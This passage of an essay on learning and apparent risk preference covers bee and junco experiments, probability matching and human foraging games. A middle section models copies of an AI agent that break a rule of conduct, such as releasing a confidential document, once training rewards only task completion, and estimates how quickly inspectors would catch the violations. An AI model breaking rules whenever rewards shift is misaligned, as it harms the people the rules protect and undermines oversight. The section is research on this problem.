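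The bee therefore corrects its estimate sooner after a lucky visit than after an unlucky one. In the long run it goes to the variable flower on only 13 per cent of its visits, although both flowers give 5 units on average. The strength of this effect depends on the *learning rate*, which is how far the estimate moves toward the latest reward after each visit, as a fraction of the distance between them. The last column of the table shows what an observer would conclude from the bee's choices if they assumed the bee knew the odds and chose with the same amount of noise.

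| Learning rate | Visits to the variable flower | Apparent value of the variable flower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.7 |
| 1/2 | 13% | 3.1 |
| 1/10 | 40% | 4.6 |
| 1/100 | 49% | 5.0 |

The observer could explain each row with a concave utility function, but would need a different one for each learning rate, and none of them would describe anything the bee wants. They would also predict the wrong behavior if the bee could see what the variable flower held each time it visited the other one. The bee would then correct its unlucky estimates as quickly as its lucky ones and choose each flower half the time, whereas a bee with a truly concave utility function would keep avoiding the variable flower.

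Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect*, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones as well. They offered it as another explanation for behaviour in individuals and organisations that people usually attribute to traits such as risk aversion or resistance to change. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, a study of sparrows, traces the idea that learners drift towards safe options in this way to work by James March in 1996. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that keep sampling an option they believe to be worse, but take smaller samples of it. In the simulations in *Learning to deal with risk*, learners that followed several standard models from economics also became risk-averse on average when their options had equal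 means.

The same process can make a bee appear to prefer risk. Suppose a bee remembers only its last visit to the variable flower. It returns nine times in ten if that visit brought more than 5 units, and one time in ten otherwise. It makes 18 per cent of its visits to the variable flower when that flower gives 9 or 1. Now suppose the flower gives 5.2 units nineteen times in twenty and 1.2 units otherwise, which is still 5 on average. Because bad visits are now rare, the bee makes 64 per cent of its visits to the variable flower, even though its learning rule and its liking for nectar haven't changed.

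Learning may even produce behavior that resembles prospect theory, in which people are cautious about gains and bold about losses. *Learning Explanation of Prospect Theory* suggests that a learner trying to predict accurately may treat extreme results as less reliable than moderate ones. Its responses would then flatten out on both sides of the result it expected, as an S-shaped utility function does, even if the learner had no such function.

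### Evolving the learning rule

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) tested whether selection would remove a learning rule that makes animals avoid good food. They simulated bumblebees with a simple neural network that chose flowers and adjusted its connections after each reward. The rule for these adjustments evolved until it was close to optimal for gathering nectar.

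The evolved bees responded quickly when the flowers' rewards changed. They also avoided variable flowers, even when they had evolved in an environment without risk, so selection could not have favoured risk aversion for its own sake. In a companion paper, *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Foraging Bees*, Niv and colleagues describe the aversion as a direct result of optimal learning.

The table of learning rates suggests why. A bee with a learning rate of 1/100 has almost no bias, but if the two flowers' yields changed, it would need dozens of visits to notice. A bee in a changeable meadow does better with a higher rate, though it then overreacts to a single bad visit. This overreaction would persist under selection because it often does little harm. When two flowers have the same average yield, a bee that avoids one of them loses no nectar on average.

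This limits what we can learn from tests with equal averages, because they measure an animal's habits in the case where those habits harm it least. *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules* makes a related point with simple rules that achieve a high long-term rate of intake. These rules also produce a preference for constant amounts of food over variable ones, and for variable delays over constant ones, as found in experiments with animals.

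Selection for a learning rule therefore need not produce a single utility function that describes how the learner handles risk. The bees were selected on a goal that was linear in nectar, but they chose as if they had a concave utility function whose curvature depended on how fast they learned.

### Probability matching

Niv and colleagues' bees also showed *probability matching*, choosing each option about as often as it was the better one. If a red light comes on 80 per cent of the time and a green one otherwise, a person who matches will predict red 80 per cent of the time and be right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. Always predicting red would raise that to 80 per cent.

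Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo showed in 2011 that matching can be the best policy for a whole type. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) restates the argument for copies of an AI agent. In each generation, all the copies face the same choice between two actions. The environment rewards one action in 80 per cent of generations and the other in the remaining 20 per cent. Each copy that took the rewarded action makes *m* new copies, and the others make none.

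If a share *f* of the copies takes the more often rewarded action, the population grows by a factor of *mf* in most generations and *m*(1 − *f*) in the rest. The expected logarithm of its growth factor is

ln *m* + 0.8 × ln *f* + 0.2 × ln(1 − *f*)

The population's long-run growth rate is highest when 0.8/*f* equals 0.2/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.8. If each successful copy makes three new ones, the population grows in the long run by a factor of 1.82 per generation, compared with 1.74 when *f* is 0.9 and 1.5 when *f* is 0.5. If every copy takes the more popular action (*f* = 1), the population triples each generation until the other action is rewarded and it dies out, which happens after five generations on average.

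The calculation is the same as for a Kelly bettor who divides all her money among the horses in a race. The reason for mixing is the same as in the river example, where a preference for mixing broke the independence axiom. But exact matching depends on the wrong choice leaving no copies. Even a flooded breeder at the river leaves some offspring, and the whole type should breed at the river if 80 per cent of years are good.

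Matching is also best only when the risk is fully shared. If the draw is shared in half of all generations and independent in the others, the best proportion is 88 per cent, and if it is always independent, the best proportion is 100 per cent. Matching is therefore a special case of bet-hedging, and selection would not produce it in every animal.

### Agents that learn from what is rewarded

Brennan and colleagues apply the model to AI agents that sometimes have to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct, for example when an assistant receives an urgent request for a confidential document. In some situations, users reward completing the task in some generations and following the rule in others. In other situations, they never reward breaking the rule.

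An agent can handle such conflicts by giving each goal a fixed weight, adding the weighted scores, and favouring the action with the higher total. This resembles a single utility function with some noise in the choice. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, the population grew about 7 per cent more slowly per generation with even the best fixed weights than with the ideal policy. The agent also became more likely to break a rule as the value of the task rose, even where people never rewarded it for doing so.

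Alternatively, the agent can count how often completing the task was rewarded in each situation. The next time that situation arises, a matching share of the agent's copies completes the task. The count starts with one imaginary reward for each action. After ten generations, with eight rewarding the task, the share is (1 + 8)/(2 + 10), or 75 per cent. After a hundred generations, with eighty rewarding it, the share is 79 per cent. In the simulated environment, the learned policy overtook the best fixed weights after about 1,260 generations, or nine experiences of each situation. After 20,000 generations, its growth was within about half a per cent of the ideal.

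Selection can produce the same pattern of choices without any learning. Suppose a population contains many types, each with its own fixed share, with the shares initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. As types with suitable shares multiply, the population's average share changes exactly as it does under the counting policy. An observer who saw only the population's choices could not tell whether its members were learning.

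An agent can also lose what it has learned in this way. Suppose people have always rewarded following the rule in some situation, and the agent then moves to a training environment that rewards only completing the task. With *h* earlier rewards for following the rule and *n* later rewards for breaking it, the share of copies that break it is (1 + *n*)/(2 + *h* + *n*). The table shows how long the earlier learning lasts. In the last column, an inspector checks one randomly chosen copy each time the situation arises.

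| Earlier rewards for following the rule | Later rewards until half the copies break it | Checks until a violation is likely to have been seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |
| Any number, with finite memory | At most 7 | At most 5 |

With ten times as much experience, the majority's behaviour lasts ten times as long, but the first violation takes only about three times as long to appear. Inspecting more copies reveals violations sooner. If the inspector checks 100 copies at a time, a violation is likely within four rounds, even after 1,000 earlier rewards.

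The last row describes an agent that gives recent results more weight. Like the bee, it moves its estimate a fixed fraction, here one tenth, of the way towards each new result. However long it has followed the rule, seven contrary rewards are enough to change which action it favours. It also never settles on the right share when people reward both actions, because every result shifts its estimate. But it adapts faster when the environment changes, whereas an agent that remembers everything may keep acting on outdated odds. Brennan and colleagues cite earlier work in which selection favoured finite memory for this reason.

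### What small neural networks learned

The counting policy is an idealised learner, so Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the same environment. Some networks learned to predict which action would be rewarded, and took each action with the predicted probability. Others used REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that makes an agent more likely to repeat its own rewarded actions. Networks of both kinds trained either on only their latest experience or on samples from their whole history (*replay*).

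| Network | Growth lost per generation after 20,000 generations |
|---|---|
| Predicts rewards, with replay | 0.1% |
| Predicts rewards, without replay | 12% |
| REINFORCE, with replay | 67% |
| REINFORCE, without replay | 73% |

Only the predicting network with replay came close to matching. The REINFORCE networks moved towards always taking the action that was rewarded more often, and their losses were still growing when training ended. This is the correct result for REINFORCE, which raises the expected reward of a single agent, because a single agent does best by always taking that action. The policy is poor only for a population whose copies all succeed or fail together. We should therefore not expect ordinary reinforcement learning to make agents hedge against shared risks unless the training rewards the growth of the whole population.

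The networks then spent 3,000 generations in an environment that rewarded only completing the task. Those that replayed past experiences broke the rules much less often. After about 21 experiences of each situation, 12 per cent of the time the predicting network with replay broke rules that people had never rewarded it for breaking, almost the same rate as the counting policy. Without replay, it broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after only three or four experiences. REINFORCE with replay kept following the rules every time, but without replay it broke them every time after ten experiences.

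Networks with the same inputs and rewards thus acquired different preferences, depending on the training goal and how much past experience they could use. These networks were tiny and had little to weigh beyond the value of the task and the importance of the rule. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a similar experiment on a language model that would vary the order of the two environments, the training goal and the use of replay.

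## Do animals and people behave as if they had one utility function?

Biologists have to infer an animal's utility function from its choices. The most direct test is to offer the same individual the same gamble under different circumstances. If its preference reverses, a utility function over gains alone can't explain its choices, but a function over reserves, or over reserves and time left, may still fit, depending on which circumstances changed.

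### Caraco's juncos

Caraco, Martindale and Whittam ran the first such test in 1980, using seven yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. One feeding station gave a fixed number of millet seeds and the other a variable number with the same average. Birds preferred the fixed number when they could expect to get enough food for the day, and the same birds preferred the variable number when they could not.

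*Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) reports 84 further tests on four birds of a related species. In Caraco's aviaries, a junco needed 765 seeds a day to maintain its weight, and it ate 163 of them in the first hour and a half. Caraco then took the food away for one to four hours and fed the bird at a set rate during the test. Each test had 24 training visits, then 25 free choices. The table shows how many tests produced a clear preference.

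| Hours without food | Seeds the bird could expect by dark (it needed 602) | Preferred constant | No clear preference | Preferred variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 585 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| 4 | 270 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

In Caraco's experiment, one bird could choose between 3 seeds for certain and an even chance of 6 or none. It took the certain seeds 22 times out of 25 when food was plentiful and 3 times out of 25 when food was shortest. This rules out a single utility function over seeds gained, but not one over reserves, because the bird had gone without food for longer before the tests in which it mostly gambled. Caraco also started those tests three hours nearer to dusk and fed the bird half as fast, so we can't tell which of these changes mattered.

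In 1990 Caraco and colleagues changed the temperature instead of the food supply. Yellow-eyed juncos chose the variable option 60 per cent of the time at 1°C and 37 per cent at 19°C. Bateson describes the choice as a fixed 3 seeds or a variable 0 or 6, while her earlier review with Alex Kacelnik gives a fixed 4 seeds or a variable 1 or 7, but in both accounts the two options have the same average. As in the earlier example of a colder night, this suggests that birds respond to their surplus over what they need. A utility function over reserves alone could explain the result only if the cold had also reduced the birds' reserves.

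Kacelnik and Bateson point out a flaw in the method of the earlier experiments. The variable station varied in delay as well as in food, because Caraco kept each bird's intake on schedule by making the wait after each reward proportional to its size. At 60 seeds an hour, a bird waited about six minutes after getting 6 seeds and hardly at all after getting none. This schedule also meant that gambling could not bring a hungry junco more food by dusk, so the birds that gambled were probably following a habit that helps in the wild.

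The temperature experiment avoided this flaw, but Kacelnik and Bateson doubt that its birds knew the odds. Many behaved similarly on all three days of testing, although they had made only eight training visits to the variable option before their first free choice. An animal needs about 96 visits to estimate an even chance to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Their doubt is a fair reason to repeat the experiment, but not knowing the odds would not by itself explain why the birds' preference changed with the temperature.

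### The record across species

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 studies of 28 species, including bees, fish, birds and mammals. In 19 of these studies, experimenters varied the amount of food and manipulated the animals' energy budgets. Fourteen of the 19 found some shift in the direction that the energy budget rule predicts, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding variance to seeking it. Four of those eight used Caraco's method of proportional waits. Kacelnik and Bateson also suspect that failures to find a switch often go unpublished. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch.

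An animal may fail to switch because it was in no danger, so its failure to switch doesn't show that it has a fixed utility function over gains. Pigeons can live for long periods at 75 or 80 per cent of their normal weight, and among birds, switches were more common in small species, which carry little fat. Defenders of threshold models can also argue that an experiment tested the wrong model, since different models predict different choices. Kacelnik and Bateson reply that this defence weakens the theory, because a theory that no negative result can refute explains little.

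In most studies that did not manipulate energy budgets, animals preferred constant amounts. In some they were indifferent, and in a few they preferred variable amounts, though more studies with this last result have appeared since. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies in which animals or people preferred an even chance of a large or small amount to getting the average of the two for certain. The species include rats, pigeons, rhesus macaques, gorillas, orangutans and Siberian jays.

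Preferences within a species also depend on details that should not matter to an agent with a fixed utility function. Rhesus macaques have often sought risk in laboratories, but they avoided it when foraging in a large enclosure. In another experiment, gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a single cup might or might not hold food, but sought it when the food was under one of several cups, although the odds were the same. If the apes understood those odds, no function over gains, reserves or time left can explain the difference. But they may have thought their chances were better with several cups, in which case their beliefs changed rather than their utilities.

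Some results support a single function more. Rufous hummingbirds have preferred an option with intermediate variance to both a constant option and a highly variable one. An animal with separate thresholds for survival and breeding might choose the same way. Researchers have also fitted utility functions to the choices of honeybees and monkeys and used them to predict choices in new situations. The monkeys' function for sweet drinks was S-shaped, so they sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. One function may therefore describe choices over gains well within an experiment, while the animal's state and surroundings stay much the same.

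### Variable amounts and variable delays

Animals respond much more consistently to variable delays before food than to variable amounts of food. Pigeons waiting for water, for example, preferred a variable delay averaging 15 seconds to a fixed 15-second delay. In Kacelnik and Bateson's review, nearly every study of delays found a preference for the variable one, and none of the few that manipulated energy budgets found a convincing switch in preference. In three studies that tested both kinds of variability in the same species, either rats or starlings, the animals tended to avoid variable amounts and seek variable delays.

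Threshold models do not predict this. A long delay takes feeding time from an animal with a deadline at dusk. McNamara and Houston found that such an animal should seek variable delays at some combinations of reserves and time left, and avoid them at others. The delay experiments are therefore evidence against a function over reserves and time left, though only for the fairly large species that researchers have tested.

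Bateson's explanation is that animals wrongly average the rates of intake from each visit, instead of dividing total food by total time. Suppose one key brings a unit of food after 10 seconds, and another brings it after 5 or 15 seconds with equal probability. In the long run both keys yield the same amount of food for the same waiting time. But an animal that averaged the rates would calculate 0.10 units a second for the first key and about 0.13 for the second, the average of 1/5 and 1/15. It would then value the variable key as highly as a fixed delay of 7.5 seconds, the harmonic mean of 5 and 15.

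Bateson and Kacelnik tested this rule on starlings by adjusting a fixed delay until the birds had no preference between it and a variable one. The result was very close to the rule's prediction, provided that the calculation included only the time between choosing and receiving food. A bird following the rule would pass up a fixed delay of 8 seconds for a variable one that averages 10. Measurements of starlings feeding on natural pastures suggest that birds following the rule there would lose a significant amount of food.

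The rule can also explain some aversion to variable amounts. A bee takes longer to drink a large drop of nectar than a small one, so variation in volume lowers its average rate per visit. Bees showed no clear preference when experimenters instead varied the nectar's concentration, which changes drinking time much less.

An animal that follows this rule has a single utility function, because it maximises the average of amount divided by delay. The function is linear in amount and convex in delay, and it stays the same whatever the animal's energy budget. It fits the delay experiments well, but it cannot explain the juncos' switch. It also differs from the function that selection would favour if fitness depended only on the total food gathered.

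Kacelnik and Bateson suggest that the rule is a side effect of how animals learn. When food arrives, the animal strengthens its association between the food and the preceding signal, and the increase is much larger after a short delay than after a long one. If the animal updates the association at every meal, short delays raise the signal's value more than long ones lower it. This would also explain why the time after a meal has so little influence. Starlings have treated predictable and unpredictable variation in delay alike, although only unpredictable variation involves risk, which again suggests that the rule comes from a general habit of learning.

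A second account starts from Weber's law of perception. People and animals distinguish two quantities by their ratio, so their errors in remembering a quantity grow in proportion to its size. Suppose a starling's errors have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the quantity, and it chooses between 4 seeds for certain and an even chance of 1 or 7. It recalls one value for each option and picks the larger. It sometimes remembers 7 seeds as fewer than 4, but almost never remembers 1 seed as more than 4, so it chooses the variable option only 45 per cent of the time. If the numbers are seconds of delay, it picks the smaller value instead, and so chooses the variable option 55 per cent of the time.

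Like the simulated bees, this bird values every unit of food equally and only seems to have a concave utility function. But Houston and Rosenström note that the theory predicts a weaker preference for variable delays than animals show, and that it always predicts aversion to a gamble with even odds of two amounts whose average equals the certain option, contrary to the 15 studies they list. They also object to accounts that assume an animal averages its perceptions or the effects of its rewards, because a learner may give recent results more weight, which makes its preference depend on the order of those results.

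An animal's choices after wins and losses can help distinguish learning from the effect of a threshold. An animal below its threshold has less need to gamble after a win and at least as much need after a loss. A learner instead returns to an option that has just paid well and leaves one that has not. Rats are very likely to repeat a gamble after a good result, and monkeys and people often abandon one after a bad result. Under the energy budget rule, a loss would never make an animal abandon the variable option.

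### Starvation as a game

Korn and Bach (2015), in *Maintaining Homeostasis by Decision-Making*, asked 22 people recruited from a student population to play a foraging game. In each round, a player started with 1 or 2 points of energy and chose one of two places to forage for up to three days. Each day used up 1 point and brought either nothing or a gain of 2 to 6 points, with the odds shown on the screen. A player whose energy reached zero starved and earned nothing for that round. The players also chose between casino wheels with the same final outcomes and probabilities as the foraging options, for a total of 960 choices across both tasks. At the end, Korn and Bach drew four rounds at random and paid 0.75 Swiss francs a point.

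For example, a player with 2 points might forage for three days in a place with a 40 per cent chance of finding 3 points each day. The player would have a 36 per cent chance of starving, and would otherwise finish with 2, 5 or 8 points. The average over all outcomes is 2.53 points.

Korn and Bach compared nine models of how people chose. Four used the average outcome, with or without its variance and skewness, and two used rank-dependent utility, in which people distort the probabilities. The other three added the probability of starvation. The best model overall used only the average outcome and a penalty for starvation. They estimated a 94 per cent probability that models with starvation were the most common type among people like the players, although these models fitted best for only 11 of the 22 players.

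The winning model is itself an expected-utility model, although Korn and Bach present its result as a success for biology over economic models based on the utility of final outcomes. With a penalty of 5 points, the example is worth 2.53 − 0.36 × 5 = 0.73. A utility function that equals the point total, except that it assigns −5 to a total of zero, gives the same value. Korn and Bach acknowledge that such a function could describe the choices, but they consider it no simpler than their model. The comparison therefore counts against the other models they tested, but not against one utility function over final reserves. It does not directly test a function over gains alone, because all nine models used final totals.

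The difference between the two versions of the game is harder to explain with a single function. The model fitted much better when the penalty could differ between versions, and players gave starvation more weight than an equal chance of winning nothing at the casino. A fixed function over final points would give both the same weight. We could still use a single function if we treated "starved" and "won nothing" as different outcomes, but we would then need independent evidence that players cared about the difference. Every player also saw the casino version first, so experience may have contributed to the difference in weights.

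Korn and Bach found no evidence that the penalty depended on the number of days. This is consistent with a function over final reserves that ignores time, but players made only one choice per round and could not adjust after a bad day. Kolling and colleagues tested repeated choices by giving people a points target to reach within eight gambles. Players took more risks as the points they needed per remaining gamble rose. This counts against a fixed function over gains and suggests a function over current points is not enough either. A value function over current points and remaining gambles could explain the result, with reaching the target as the only final goal.

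### Rich and poor surroundings

In *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024) looked for similar shifts when there was no target. In two online experiments, people repeatedly chose between 10 points for certain and a gamble that paid a stated number of points or nothing. The chances of winning were generally lower in a "poor" block of gambles than in a "rich" one, but nobody told the participants about the blocks. In the first experiment, one group started with the poor block and the other with the rich one. The table shows how often they gambled.

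| Order of blocks | Gambles accepted in poor block | Gambles accepted in rich block |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, then rich | 66% | 57% |
| Rich, then poor | 56% | 51% |

People gambled more during and after the poor block. The differences held when Mochizuki and colleagues compared only gambles that appeared in both blocks, so a fixed utility function over gains does not fit the results. In the second experiment, both groups started and finished with the same intermediate block. The group that had a rich block in between became more cautious by the end than the group that had a poor one, although the direct comparison of their final blocks was not statistically significant.

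Maximising the chance of survival is itself a way of maximising expected utility, as it was for the bird at dusk, so Mochizuki and colleagues draw a false contrast when they conclude that people maximise fitness rather than utility. Their participants did become less willing to gamble after doing well, as if they had a minimum to reach, whereas someone with logarithmic utility over total points would have become slightly more willing.

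Yet the experiment set no minimum, and the points that people had accumulated explained little of the pattern. Mochizuki and colleagues could reproduce the shifts in simulations without accumulated points, but not without two other influences. These were how a gamble's odds compared with others in the same block and how that block compared with the previous one. This is evidence against a utility function over points alone, and against one over points and gambles left. Expectations about future gambles might reconcile the second function with the results, but a simpler explanation is that a 50 per cent chance looks better among worse chances. The monkey neurons that responded to whichever reward was better, and not to a fixed amount, suggest how a brain might make such comparisons.

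Mochizuki and colleagues did not measure anyone's needs or test models in which the utility function adjusts to the range of recent rewards. They acknowledge that such models could probably explain how the shifts arise. An adjusting function might be useful in natural surroundings, but it would not be a single function of points.

### What laboratory stakes leave out

A player who starved in Korn and Bach's game lost only a few francs. Players' choices may reflect habits that once protected people from hunger, or a dislike of winning nothing, and with stakes this small, we cannot tell which. Food mattered more to the juncos than the francs did to the players, but Kacelnik and Bateson point out that nobody knows how much fitness a bird gains by choosing the variable option 60 per cent of the time in the cold instead of 37 per cent.

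Even measurements of survival may not be enough to establish an animal's utility function. Mayack and Naug constructed one for honeybees by feeding them different amounts and counting how many were alive after 6 or 24 hours without food. Houston and Rosenström object that the value of a worker's food also depends on the growth of its colony, and that the value of reserves changes with the environment. To find the bee's true utility function, a researcher would have to trace how its choices affect the colony's reproduction.

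Laboratory conditions may also leave out an animal's best response. A reviewer of Caraco's paper noted that the juncos experienced a sudden shortage in an otherwise good environment. Where food is always scarce, a bird might survive longer by using less energy and continuing to avoid variance. Of the 59 studies that Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed, only one observed wild animals living freely in their natural habitat, and only one used natural food sources.
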